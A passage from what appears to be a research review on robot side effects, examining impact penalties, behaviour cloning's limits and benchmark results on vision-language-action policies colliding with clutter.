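
The choice of baseline matters less in most robot benchmarks. On a simulated tabletop where only the robot moves things, the starting state is practically the same as the state that would result if the robot did nothing. The two would differ in a home, where a robot with a starting-state baseline would have a reason to take back a mug that someone had just picked up.

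### Tests in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns lie in between and don't affect the score. Agents trained without a penalty for side effects became good at the task but damaged many green patterns. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as they stopped wandering about, but didn't fall further as they became more skilled.

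Wainwright and Eckersley then penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. In static worlds, a moderate penalty reduced the damage, while larger ones led the agent to do nothing. In worlds with spawners, which keep producing new cells at random, the agent tended to destroy the spawners because this kept the world closer to its starting state.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary reward that a small network had derived from random exploration. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained the same way but without a penalty.

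| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

The starting-state penalty prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation in the second and third tasks, but it also reduced reward more. With spawners, it usually left the agent with no reward. These results show that a general penalty can work without a list of fragile things, at least on levels where the agent trained. They also depend heavily on the weight λ, since raising it too far made the agent stop moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this by adjusting λ while the agent runs, with a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur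 in the long run.

### The behaviour cloning loss

Behaviour cloning has no reward from which to subtract a penalty. Averaged over many demonstrations, its loss, the negative log-probability of the recorded actions, splits into two parts:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\Big[H\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid o)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\Big]$$

Here *o* is everything the policy receives, including the instruction, and *D* is the distribution of these inputs in the demonstrations. π_D is how often the demonstrators chose each action for a given input. *H* measures how varied their choices were, and training can't change it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the policy matches the demonstrators' choices and positive otherwise. Training therefore only brings the policy closer to what the demonstrators did, on the inputs they encountered.

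An irrelevant object affects the loss only if it changes what the demonstrators do. Their reasons for a detour make no difference.

### Four routes to a side effect

The formula leaves four ways for a cloned policy to disturb an object.

The demonstrators may have disturbed irrelevant objects themselves. If 5 of 50 demonstrations brush a cup at the same point, a policy that has the lowest possible loss and samples actions in proportion to their probabilities will brush it about one time in ten. The loss penalises a policy for being more careful than its demonstrators. This matters in practice because many of RoboCasa's generated demonstrations contain collisions, as Nasiriany and colleagues acknowledged.

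Another possibility is that no demonstration had an object in the way. If every recording shows the arm reaching straight across an empty table, *D* contains no scene with a bottle in the middle, so the loss doesn't depend on what the policy would do in one. The policy might still steer around the bottle because its pretrained network generalises well, but training on these demonstrations doesn't select for that, even if the demonstrators were perfectly careful and the policy fits their actions perfectly.

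The policy may also have tied the demonstrators' avoidance to the wrong cue. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) use the term "causal confusion" for cases where a cloned policy fails because it misidentifies what caused the demonstrator's actions. In their example, a light on a car's dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on fits the recordings very well, but on the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. In a kitchen, suppose the toaster stands in the same corner in every demonstration. A policy that always swings left at that corner fits the data as well as one that swings away from toasters, but it hits the toaster if someone moves the toaster to the left.

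The usual check on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem, because the misleading cue works there too. De Haan and colleagues showed this by adding a record of the previous action to the input in several simple control tasks and video games. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in which a policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one without them, but averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. Results varied widely between runs, so the increase in collisions is more certain than its size.

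"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" trains one network with randomly chosen parts of the input hidden, which in effect gives a separate policy for every subset of inputs. It then looks for the best subset, either by asking the expert what to do in states where the policies choose different actions or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. Comparing rewards can still leave irrelevant objects unprotected, because if the reward leaves out a toaster, a policy that ignores the toaster can score as well as one that avoids it, or better.

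A remedy that hides everything except the target from the policy could also make side effects worse. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a cup that always stands next to a bowl during training, so the robot may locate the cup by looking at the bowl. Teaching the policy to ignore the bowl should help it find the cup, but the policy needs to know where the bowl is to avoid hitting it. *GABRIL* (2025) guides the policy with records of where people looked, which may be safer if people glance at obstacles as well as targets.

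Finally, small errors can carry the policy into states that no one demonstrated, because its actions determine its next observations. If every demonstrator kept the gripper at least 10 cm from a glass and the policy drifts 2 cm closer, it has no example of how to back off.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if a policy departs from the demonstrator's action with probability ε per step on the demonstrator's own states, its expected extra cost over *T* steps is at most T²ε, where one step can cost at most 1. The bound grows with the square of *T* because, in the worst case, one error takes the policy into unfamiliar states for the rest of the rollout, and every later action is also wrong.

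In a 200-step task with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 steps, a policy that recovered from every slip at once would make an average of 0.2 wrong moves per rollout. If it never recovered, about 18% of rollouts would go wrong, and the average would be about 19 wrong moves. The bound is 40. Doubling the task to 400 steps raises the average without recovery to about 70, nearly four times as many.

This is a worst case, and real policies often recover. A wrong move also may not touch anything, and in an empty workspace most would do no damage. Compounding error therefore threatens irrelevant objects mainly in long tasks and tight spaces. Ross and Bagnell instead proposed training over several rounds of interaction, so that the policy also learns from states its own actions lead to.

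### What an intact vase can reveal

In these arguments, people's preferences are missing from the training data. But careful people leave evidence of what they value, even when they don't mention it. If a vase has stood in someone's hallway for years and is still whole, they have probably been walking around it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They imagine a person, Alice, who acts in a room for *T* steps before the robot arrives. The robot observes only the final state, *s₀*. Alice's unknown reward is a weighted sum of features of the room, such as the number of broken vases, and θ is the list of weights. The algorithm assumes that Alice usually, but not always, picks actions that serve her reward well. It then considers every history *h* that could have led to *s₀* and adds up their probabilities:

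$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{h} p(h, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

The method searches for the weights that make the observed room most probable, while a prior keeps them from becoming extreme. The robot then acts on a combination of these weights and the reward its designer specified.

Each trip Alice makes across the room without breaking the vase is evidence that she is careful around it. As a simplified example, suppose she would break it on 70% of trips if she didn't care about it, and on 1% if she were careful. A trip that leaves the vase whole is then 0.99/0.30, or 3.3, times as likely if she is careful. Five such trips in a row are about 390 times as likely.

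The algorithm did well in small gridworlds. When the designer rewarded the robot only for reaching a door, it avoided a vase on the way. It also left a moving toy train alone, whereas a penalty on any change from the starting state led the robot to break the train at once so that it would stop moving. In another test, the train needed a fresh battery to keep running, but the designer's reward didn't cover the train. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train running because it was running at the start and one battery had already been used. The robot therefore delivered a new battery. Under relative reachability, an impact penalty, using up a battery counted as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop. Inferring preferences can thus help a robot distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, which a general penalty on impact can't do.

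The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route but on the robot's. Even a careless Alice would have left that vase intact, so the ratio in the example above would be 1 no matter how many trips she made. The algorithm gave the vase almost no weight, and the robot broke it.

Shah and colleagues found that the robot avoided the vase if the algorithm didn't know where Alice had started. Some of her possible routes then passed through the vase, so finding it intact was again evidence that she wanted it unbroken. The robot behaved correctly, but the algorithm had inferred that Alice took care to avoid the vase when it may never have been in her way.

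The method also needs a handwritten list of relevant features and a model of how the world responds to actions. A robot with a camera in a new kitchen has neither, and Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. Behaviour cloning makes even less use of the evidence, because its loss does not depend on how the vase came to be intact.

### Predictions about adding demonstrations

More demonstrations of the same kind should mostly reduce slips. Halving the error rate in the 200-step example roughly halves the expected number of wrong moves, so some accidental knocks should disappear. But the new demonstrations contain the same habits, empty spaces and misleading cues. If Alice keeps taking the same route, they also add little evidence about her preferences. On both arguments, the success rate should therefore rise more than disturbance falls. Unsafe successes could even become more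 common, as rollouts that used to hit something and fail now hit something and succeed.

Asking demonstrators to be careful should help more in cluttered workspaces, where they would otherwise hit more things. In an empty workspace, careful and careless people move in much the same way, so the instruction should change very little.

Cluttered demonstrations should help most when the demonstrators avoid the clutter and its position varies. If they knock it over, the policy learns to do the same. If the clutter never moves, the policy may learn only a fixed detour, which would fit the data less well if positions varied. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses the same principle, changing the starting state to find misleading inputs and hide them from the policy. In two simple simulated control tasks, this worked almost as well as removing those inputs by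 hand. Very careful demonstrations could also leave a gap, because people who never come near a cup never show how to move away from one. A few recordings that begin with the gripper too close might help more than many flawless ones.

The two arguments disagree about objects that appear in no demonstration. One holds that the loss protects only what the demonstrators had to avoid, so training a policy among cups and bottles does little to make it avoid a toaster. The other treats careful behaviour as evidence of a general preference. On that view, the demonstrators' detours around cups and bottles also support a broader rule of leaving things alone, which might be the easiest rule for a pretrained model to fit to those detours. Experiments can distinguish between these views by changing the demonstrations and counting how often the policy disturbs kinds of objects that were absent from training.

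## Experiments that put objects in the robot's way

Behaviour cloning may teach a policy to avoid only what the demonstrators had to avoid. A direct way to test this is to put obstacles in a trained policy's path and count how many it hits. Four benchmarks do this in simulation. They differ in how many obstacles they add, where they place them, and whether the policies encountered any during training.

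### Clutter in RoboPRO

In RoboPRO, Li and colleagues place 6 to 15 obstacles in the space that the robot's arms sweep through during a successful demonstration. The robot has to steer around these objects, whereas it could ignore clutter at the edge of a table. About 70% of them are tall, such as bottles, plant pots and trophies, and the rest are low, such as staplers and tissue boxes. They stand at least 5 cm apart, and none is the target of an instruction.

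Li and colleagues trained three VLAs: X-VLA, π0 and its successor, π0.5. Half of the 16,000 demonstrations came from cluttered scenes and half from clean ones, which contain only the furniture and the objects the task needs. A motion planner that avoids collisions produced all the demonstrations, so each policy had examples of avoidance for all 80 tasks. Each policy then attempted every task 20 times in each type of scene.

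| Policy | Scenes | Success | Hard success | Disturbed an object | Pressed on furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Clean | 50% | 47% | 3% | 7% |
| X-VLA | Cluttered | 40% | 28% | 35% | 6% |
| π0 | Clean | 60% | 56% | 3% | 12% |
| π0 | Cluttered | 47% | 33% | 37% | 12% |
| π0.5 | Clean | 70% | 66% | 3% | 9% |
| π0.5 | Cluttered | 61% | 48% | 27% | 8% |

Contact with furniture barely changed, but the share of rollouts with a disturbed object rose from 3% in clean scenes to between 27% and 37% in cluttered ones. The share rose partly because a clean scene has few other objects to hit, so the rate in cluttered scenes is more informative than the increase. Even after training on 8,000 demonstrations of avoidance, the best policy disturbed something in more than a quarter of its cluttered rollouts.

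The ordinary success rate understates the effect of clutter, which lowered π0.5's success by 9 percentage points and its hard success by 18. The share of successes that were unsafe rose from 6–7% for each policy in clean scenes to 21% for π0.5 and 30% for the other two policies in cluttered scenes.

The gap was widest in the larger kitchen, which has a refrigerator, deep cabinets and storage baskets. Clutter there lowered π0.5's success rate from 73% to 65% and its hard success rate from 64% to 39%. About 40% of its successes with clutter were unsafe, compared with 11% in the small kitchen. The robot may have less room to go around objects when reaching into a deep cabinet, though the tasks in the two kitchens also differ.

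Li and colleagues also broke down the results for π0.5 and X-VLA by the number of obstacles. Going from zero to six obstacles lowered hard success by 16 points for π0.5 and 21 for X-VLA, and roughly tripled the collision rate, which includes collisions with furniture. Adding more made little difference, and with 15 obstacles the collision rates were 37% and 38%. Each policy was tested in only 160 rollouts per number of obstacles, so a change of a few points from one number to the next could be due to chance.

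RoboPRO records at most one collision per rollout, so a robot that knocks over one bottle gets the same score as a robot that knocks over five. The collision rate could therefore plateau even if the nine extra obstacles led to more toppled objects. The experiment also has no scenes with one to five obstacles, where most of the increase in collision rate must occur.

π0.5 had more collisions in longer tasks. Averaged over clean and cluttered scenes, it had a collision in 32% of rollouts for tasks that chain two to four skills, compared with 19% for single-skill tasks. Unsafe successes made up 9% of rollouts in both groups, so the difference came entirely from failed rollouts with a collision, which rose from 10% to 23%. Li and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors, though the collisions may also have caused some of the failures.

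### Fixed, moving and unfamiliar obstacles

In LIBERO-Safety's tabletop avoidance suite, the obstacles are familiar stationary objects at the first level, objects that move along a line or a circle at the second, and stationary objects with unfamiliar shapes at the third. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight VLAs on collision-free demonstrations that included the first two levels but not the third. The table gives the share of rollouts, out of 150 per entry, that reached the goal without violating a safety constraint.

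| Policy | Fixed, familiar | Moving | Fixed, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13.3% | 3.3% | 12.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 65.3% | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| π0 | 0.7% | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| π0.5 | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| UniVLA | 38.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| VLA-JEPA | 52.7% | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 55.3% | 48.7% | 52.7% |

Seven of the eight policies scored at most about 5 points lower with unfamiliar shapes than with familiar ones. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning method, scored 25 points lower. Six policies did worse with moving obstacles, while π0 and π0.5 did better. Each level has its own five tasks, so some of these differences may come from the tasks instead of the obstacles. The obstacles at the third level are unfamiliar relative to the fine-tuning data, but similar objects may have appeared in pretraining.

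A more controlled test ran π0.5 on the first level and changed one feature of the scenes at a time. In the original scenes, the policy succeeded in 58.0% of rollouts and collided in 2.7%. With unseen objects, the collision rate rose only to 3.3%. Moving the objects to a new layout raised it to 6.3%, although the success rate hardly changed, at 56.3%. With a different camera angle or starting pose for the robot, the collision rate was 4.7%. If each condition had 150 rollouts, as in the main evaluation, even the new layout caused only five or six more collisions than the original scenes.

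RoboPRO gives a similar result for unfamiliar objects. On 12 of its tasks, Li and colleagues changed surface textures and swapped in unseen obstacles or targets. On average, these changes moved the collision rate by −1 to +5 percentage points, from starting values of 24–27%.

The small effect of new shapes suggests that avoidance extends beyond the particular objects in the demonstrations, so a policy trained among cups and bottles might also avoid a toaster. But a policy that had memorised a detour around one spot would also avoid a new object placed there, and it would hit more things once the layout changed. Cui and colleagues provide some evidence against pure memorisation. When they removed all the obstacles, π0.5 took a direct path to the target instead of repeating the detour. It therefore seems to respond to an obstacle's presence, but may locate it less accurately in a new arrangement.

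Most failures in such scenes are probably avoidable. In a related LIBERO-Safety suite, simulated hands hold unfamiliar objects in the robot's way. A motion planner with privileged information about the scene completed 87% of these rollouts without a collision. π0.5 completed 51.3% and collided in 10.0%.

### Obstacles left out of training

*VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned six VLAs on human demonstrations from only the easiest level of each task suite. In the static-obstacle suite, that level has no obstacles, so the fine-tuning data for these tasks included no demonstrations of avoiding them. The next level adds one fragile object, and the hardest adds two.

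π0 succeeded in 98% of rollouts with no obstacle, 74% with one and 32% with two, the hardest level, where it still had the highest success rate of the six policies. Its average accumulated safety cost rose from 0 to 8.0 and then 28.1. With two obstacles, UniVLA succeeded in only 18% of rollouts and had the highest cost, 60.6. A higher cost means more frequent, longer or more severe violations, but the costs can't be converted into a number of objects hit.

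Zhang and colleagues point out that a low cost can also mean that the robot did very little. SmolVLA, a smaller model, never succeeded with an obstacle present, yet its cost of 2.6 with two obstacles was the lowest of the six.

Moving obstacles were harder still. In that suite, π0 succeeded in 92% of rollouts when the extra object stood still, 64% when it moved in a straight line and 10% when two objects followed curved paths. Its cost in these three settings was 6.0, 3.3 and 40.2. No policy succeeded in more than 26% of rollouts at the hardest level.

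Another suite keeps a hazard, such as a lit candle, in the scene but changes its position. π0 succeeded in 74% of rollouts when the candle was away from the robot's path, and in none when it was beside the path or across it. All six policies had higher costs with the hazard beside the path than with it farther away. The hazard's presence alone can't explain these differences, because it was always there. However, the demonstrations only included layouts with the hazard away from the path, so the policies faced an unfamiliar layout as well as a tighter route.

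### Tighter scenes in ForesightSafety-VLA

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built the 66 scenarios in *ForesightSafety-VLA* by adding hazards to existing simulated tasks and tightening their limits on force and distance. The most relevant suite requires the robot to keep a minimum distance from obstacles, table edges and forbidden zones. OpenVLA-OFT completed 39% of these rollouts without a violation. ACT, a behaviour cloning policy and the weakest of the four policies with full results, completed 16%. Because the suite combines obstacles with edges and zones, these figures don't show how often the robot disturbed objects. The monitoring software also checks whether distractors move too far, but the reported scores combine this with other violations.

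In a separate test on ten scenarios, Lyu and colleagues added hazards and clutter and reduced the free space in two steps. For all five policies, each step lowered the share of safe successes and raised the accumulated risk. The decline was steeper than when they reworded the instructions or degraded the camera images. The steps changed several features of the scene at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of clutter.

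Across the full benchmark, the weaker policies were also less safe. Of OpenVLA-OFT's successes, 12.5% were unsafe, compared with 37.5% of ACT's. Violations also occurred in 29% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures and 54% of ACT's. These counts cover every kind of hazard, including heat and excessive force. RoboPRO partly supports the link between success and safety. Under clutter, π0.5 had the highest success rate and the fewest collisions, but X-VLA had fewer collisions than π0 despite succeeding less often.

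### Why the rates can't be compared

The same policy's success rate can vary widely between benchmarks. π0 reached its goal in 74% of VLA-Arena's rollouts with one obstacle, 47% of RoboPRO's cluttered rollouts, and 0.7% of LIBERO-Safety's rollouts with fixed obstacles. The last figure is probably low partly because of how π0 was trained. Cui and colleagues trained π0 and π0.5 for the same number of steps, but used 32 examples per step for π0 and 256 for π0.5.

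Collision rates vary as widely. π0.5 had a collision in 32% of RoboPRO's cluttered rollouts but in only 2.7% of those among LIBERO-Safety's fixed obstacles. The number and placement of obstacles are likely causes, since RoboPRO puts at least six in the arms' path. RoboPRO also monitors all non-target objects and the furniture, and its robot has two arms that can hit them. The collision threshold can't explain the gap, because LIBERO-Safety has the lower rate even though it counts any contact with a designated obstacle, while RoboPRO ignores small nudges.

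The amount of relevant training differs too. LIBERO-Safety provides nearly 500 demonstrations per training task, RoboPRO provides 200, half of them with obstacles, and VLA-Arena's main experiments use 50 from the easiest level. The accumulated costs in VLA-Arena and ForesightSafety-VLA can't be read as collision rates. In ForesightSafety-VLA, they start to grow when the robot comes too close, before it touches anything.

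Even two benchmarks that count every touch could give different results because they place objects differently. *Distracted Robot* (2025), which tests five VLAs in cluttered scenes, counts any contact with a distractor as a collision. But it keeps distractors a minimum distance from the target and doesn't allow them to block more than half of it from view. To compare benchmarks fairly, researchers would need to run the same trained policy in the same scenes and score the recordings under each benchmark's rules. Until someone does this, comparisons within one benchmark are much more reliable than comparisons between benchmarks.

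### Missing the target or hitting what stands in between

Clutter can make a policy fail in two ways that need different fixes. The policy may not recognise the target, so the robot reaches for the wrong object, or it may recognise the target but the robot hits other objects on the way to it.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for failed recognition. Success rates were over 50% lower with at least five distractors near the target than with none. Almost all of the drop between sparse and cluttered scenes came from robots approaching or grasping the wrong object. TiPToP, which combines a vision-language model with a separate planner, succeeded nearly twice as often as the best VLA, but its success rate also dropped sharply in clutter. The comparison groups rollouts by how cluttered their scenes were, so the cluttered scenes may have been harder in other ways too.

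VLA-Arena reports a similar result. In its static-distractor suite, Zhang and colleagues surround the target with a few similar-looking objects. This cut π0's success rate from 92% to 2%, whereas one obstacle in the path left it at 74%. The tasks differ, but the gap is large, and the policy and its training were the same.

In RoboPRO, the unsafe successes are evidence for the second explanation. A robot that delivers the right object must have identified it eventually, so failed recognition can't be the whole reason it disturbed something else. The published rates allow each policy's rollouts to be divided into four outcomes, accurate to within a point or two because of rounding:

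| Policy | Scenes | Safe success | Unsafe success | Failure with collision | Failure without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Clean | 47% | 3% | 6% | 44% |
| X-VLA | Cluttered | 28% | 12% | 27% | 33% |
| π0 | Clean | 56% | 4% | 11% | 29% |
| π0 | Cluttered | 33% | 14% | 31% | 22% |
| π0.5 | Clean | 66% | 4% | 8% | 22% |
| π0.5 | Cluttered | 48% | 13% | 19% | 20% |

Clutter made failures with a collision more common for all three policies and failures without one less common. Some of these collisions may be recognition errors, because RoboPRO also counts carrying off the wrong object as a collision. This could explain the apparent conflict with *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*. Li and colleagues show examples of both collisions and recognition errors. In one, the robot knocks down a bottle while carrying something else. In another, it puts an apple on top of a distractor instead of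 on the table.

Even a run that completes the task unsafely can begin with a recognition error. *Distracted Robot* describes policies that seem to reach for the wrong object before grasping the right one, and they could easily disturb something during the first reach. A trial on a physical robot gives a clearer case of a robot sweeping through an object in its path. Cui and colleagues had π0 move a blue bowl to a white plate with a fragile bottle in between, and the robot took the direct route and tipped the bottle over. This single demonstration shows that the error happens outside simulation, but not how often.

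Some failures fit neither explanation. π0.5 succeeded in 58.0% of rollouts with LIBERO-Safety's fixed obstacles and collided in 2.7%, so about 39% failed in other ways. In some of these failures, the robot carefully grasped the wrong object. In others, the policy had learned to keep away from obstacles but not how to get past them, and the robot stopped, moved back and forth, or took such a long detour that it ran out of time or got its arm stuck in an awkward position.

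An experimenter could separate failures of avoidance from failures of recognition by moving the objects from the robot's path to the side of the table, where they stay in view. Failures that disappeared would point to avoidance, and those that remained would point to recognition. The policy would need training on both layouts, because an unfamiliar one could itself cause errors. Recording which object the gripper first closes on would also distinguish a wrong grasp from an accidental push.

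## Experiments that change the demonstrations

The results under clutter show how often trained policies hit things, but not how much of this comes from their demonstrations. To find out, researchers keep the test scenes the same and change the training data. They can change what the demonstrators do to the objects around them, which situations the demonstrations cover (for example, by adding scenes with obstacles), or how many demonstrations they record. These properties tend to change together. Throwing out clumsy demonstrations leaves fewer of them, and recording more usually brings in new object layouts. A comparison isolates one property only if the two training sets match in the others.

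### What the demonstrators do

Behaviour cloning copies needless actions along with useful ones. *Don't Copy the Teacher* (Min and colleagues, 2022) raised this problem for agents in simulated homes that carry out tasks described in a conversation. The human demonstrators took actions that the task didn't need, and agents trained on the recordings did too. Some needless actions, such as picking up a bowl for no reason, are side effects.

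*MobileH2R* (2025) uses software-generated demonstrations to train a mobile robot to take objects from a person's hand. The robot's rate of contact with the person was 10.9%. Removing safety features from the demonstrations raised it to 16.1% in one version and 19.8% in another. These figures concern people, not objects, but they fit the same pattern of less careful demonstrations producing less careful policies.

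Balaji and colleagues tested the effect on objects. They had people steer a simulated robot through five tasks that can be finished with or without damage:

| Task | Main damage expected | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Put a cereal box on a shelf | Fragile objects on the shelf | 90 |
| Pour water into a cup | Laptop next to the cup | 60 |
| Pick up an egg | The egg | 90 |
| Wipe a countertop | The robot | 60 |
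| Put firewood in a lit fireplace | The robot | 60 |

For half of the demonstrations of each task, the operators saw only the ordinary video. For the other half, the screen also showed a live health bar for every object the software tracked, and the software could tint damaged objects red. The bars revealed damage that the camera missed, such as a wine bottle falling behind the furniture.

Balaji and colleagues then trained separate policies on five selections of this data:

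| Selection | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| All data | Every demonstration |
| With feedback | Only demonstrations recorded with health bars |
| Without feedback | Only demonstrations recorded without them |
| Filtered episodes | Demonstrations in which every object's health stayed at 95 or above |
| Filtered time steps | All time steps except those followed by too much damage within the next eight steps |

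Each policy attempted its task 30 times, with small random changes to the objects' positions and sizes. The policies trained on all the data, or only on demonstrations without feedback, usually finished their tasks but often caused damage. Policies trained on the other three selections finished safely substantially more often, and finished overall only slightly less often.

In the wiping task, the policy trained on all the data finished every rollout, but only about 35% of them safely. The expected damage there is to the robot, from pressing too hard, so this figure is weak evidence about effects on unrelated objects. In the more relevant shelving task, the policy trained without feedback put the box on the shelf safely in only 4 of 30 rollouts (13%).

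Comparing demonstrations with and without feedback is a fairly clean test of how their content affects the policy, because the two sets are the same size and cover the same tasks. Practice could still explain part of the difference if the operators recorded most of the feedback demonstrations later, when they were more skilled. Filtering out damaging episodes reduces the number of demonstrations as well as changing their content, and it may remove difficult layouts in which damage was hard to avoid. The policy would then get fewer examples of the scenes where it needs them.

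Filtering by time step keeps more data but checks only the next eight steps for damage. If an operator pushes a bottle towards the edge of a shelf and it falls 20 steps later, the push stays in the training data because the fall is outside that window. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that a small window makes the filter short-sighted. They chose eight steps because their policies predict eight actions at a time.

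### Learning which neighbour to touch

In the shelving task, the shelf holds a wine bottle, a beer bottle, a wine glass and a paper bag of flour. Balaji and colleagues plotted the paths of two policies. The policy trained without feedback kept pushing the cereal box towards the fragile objects, while the one trained on safer, filtered episodes more often steered it to the right, towards the flour bag.

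In the simulation, a wine glass can bear 15 N without damage, and each newton above that removes 100 health points, which is all it has. The flour bag has a limit of 150 N, and the software counts only a tenth of the force on it, so the robot would have to press on the bag with more than 1,500 N, about the weight of 150 kg, to damage it.

The filtered policy learned to prefer contact with a sturdy neighbouring object, not to avoid contact altogether. This seems sensible, since Balaji and colleagues describe some contact as necessary for placing the box. But pushing the bag along the shelf could still count as a disturbance under a distance rule. An owner who cared about the bag's position as well as its condition would need a different filter.

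The policy's input also made the objects easier to tell apart. It received masks marking the pixels of each task object, including the bottles and the glass, instead of ordinary camera images. A policy that works from raw images would first have to recognise which objects on the shelf are fragile, so the same demonstrations might improve its behaviour less.

A test on a physical arm suggests that safer behaviour can carry over from simulation. Balaji and colleagues took policies for the shelving and pouring tasks and ran them on a Franka Panda arm without further training. One policy for each task had learned from demonstrations without feedback, and the other from filtered episodes. Each attempted its task ten times. Adding up the two tasks, the published percentages correspond to these outcomes:

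| Outcome | Without feedback | Filtered episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 1 | 13 |
| Completed unsafely | 13 | 2 |
| Failed unsafely | 2 | 1 |
| Failed safely | 4 | 4 |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 15 of 20 trials to 3, a drop of 60 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 30 to 77). If the two training sets made no difference, a gap this large would occur about once in 3,000 experiments. Task completion hardly changed, at 14 and 15 trials, so the safer policies weren't simply doing less.

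Removing damaging demonstrations may not account for the whole improvement. The filtered set drew on recordings from both collection conditions, so it also included demonstrations made with health bars and may have been larger. Both policies also received the objects' positions directly instead of finding them in camera images. The result still matters because both tasks put irrelevant objects at risk and the improvement on real hardware was large.

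### Training only on safe demonstrations

If damaging demonstrations were the whole problem, a policy trained only on safe ones should cause few side effects. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, provide a way to see how much unsafe behaviour remains. Their benchmark has 200 simulated household tasks in six families:

| Family | Tasks | Main safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter | 55 | Take an object out of dense tableware without dropping or toppling anything |
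| Cabinet | 35 | Put an object in a drawer without dropping or toppling anything |
| Stack | 28 | Move stacked tableware and boxes without dropping or toppling anything |
| Lid | 30 | Put the lid on a container before moving it |
| Jar | 26 | Close a jar before lifting it |
| Dusty | 26 | Never touch or drop the food while cleaning a container and filling it |

In 26 of the Clutter tasks, the robot carries a filled container and must not spill the contents. Software checks these rules at every time step but lets the rollout continue after a violation, so a policy can reach its goal despite breaking a rule. Only some of the rules protect objects unrelated to the task. The Lid and Jar rules concern the object the robot is supposed to handle, and a robot can also break the Clutter rule by dropping its target. The overall violation rates therefore only partly measure side effects.

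Peng and colleagues released 8,000 demonstrations, 40 for each task. They started from 1,547 tested grasps for 221 objects. For each task family, they specified a sequence of movements, such as a free approach, a straight lift or a motion in contact with an object, and a motion planner filled in the details. The software ran every planned motion and discarded any that failed the task or broke a safety rule. People could also record demonstrations by steering the arm, and these had to pass the same checks.

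The researchers fine-tuned four VLAs on these demonstrations, with a separate model for each task family. After fine-tuning, the policies completed between 7.5% and 29.8% of rollouts safely, up from close to zero. But between 6% and 21% of the successful rollouts still broke a rule. Every demonstration was safe, so the policies can't have copied these violations directly.

The total number of violations understates the improvement because the policies often did nothing before fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues therefore record whether the robot ever touched an object that matters to the task, which they call engagement. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 engaged in 41% of rollouts and broke a rule in 54% of those, or about 22% of all rollouts. After fine-tuning, it engaged in 84% of rollouts and broke a rule in 21% of those, or about 18% of all rollouts. The overall rate fell much less than the rate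 among engaged rollouts because the policy engaged about twice as often after fine-tuning.

For the other two policies with results before and after fine-tuning, the extra activity outweighed the extra care:

| Policy | Rollouts with a violation before | After | Among engaged rollouts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 22.3% | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| π0 | 16.7% | 23.8% | About 25% |
| SmolVLA | 16.8% | 37.3% | 42.1% |

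The violation rate among engaged rollouts fell for all three. A household would still see more violations in total, because a robot that reaches for objects more often has more chances to knock them over.

These results compare training on safe demonstrations with no task-specific training. Without a third group trained on the same number of careless demonstrations, they can't isolate the effect of the demonstrations' content. The demonstrations also aren't the only influence on violations. After fine-tuning on the same data, π0 and π0.5 had almost the same success rate, about 32%, but violations occurred in 23.8% of π0's rollouts and 17.5% of π0.5's. Differences in the models or their earlier training must account for at least part of that gap.

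### Demonstrations with and without obstacles

Even careful demonstrators can't show a policy how to avoid a bottle if there is no bottle in the scene. Li and colleagues tested this by training π0.5 on different parts of the RoboPRO data. The same motion planner produced all the demonstrations, so they were equally careful in every part. The obstacles' positions varied, so a single memorised detour should be a poor fit.

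The researchers chose 12 tasks of medium difficulty, three from each of the four environments, and tested every version on them. The last column follows from the two before it:

| Training scenes | Demonstrations | Success, clean | Success, cluttered | Hard success, cluttered | Unsafe share of cluttered successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 8,000 | 71.2% | 23.8% | 15.8% | 34% |
| Cluttered only | 8,000 | 66.7% | 55.4% | 38.3% | 31% |
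| Half of each | 8,000 | 77.9% | 50.2% | 36.0% | 28% |
| Half of each | 16,000 | 78.7% | 51.3% | 33.7% | 34% |

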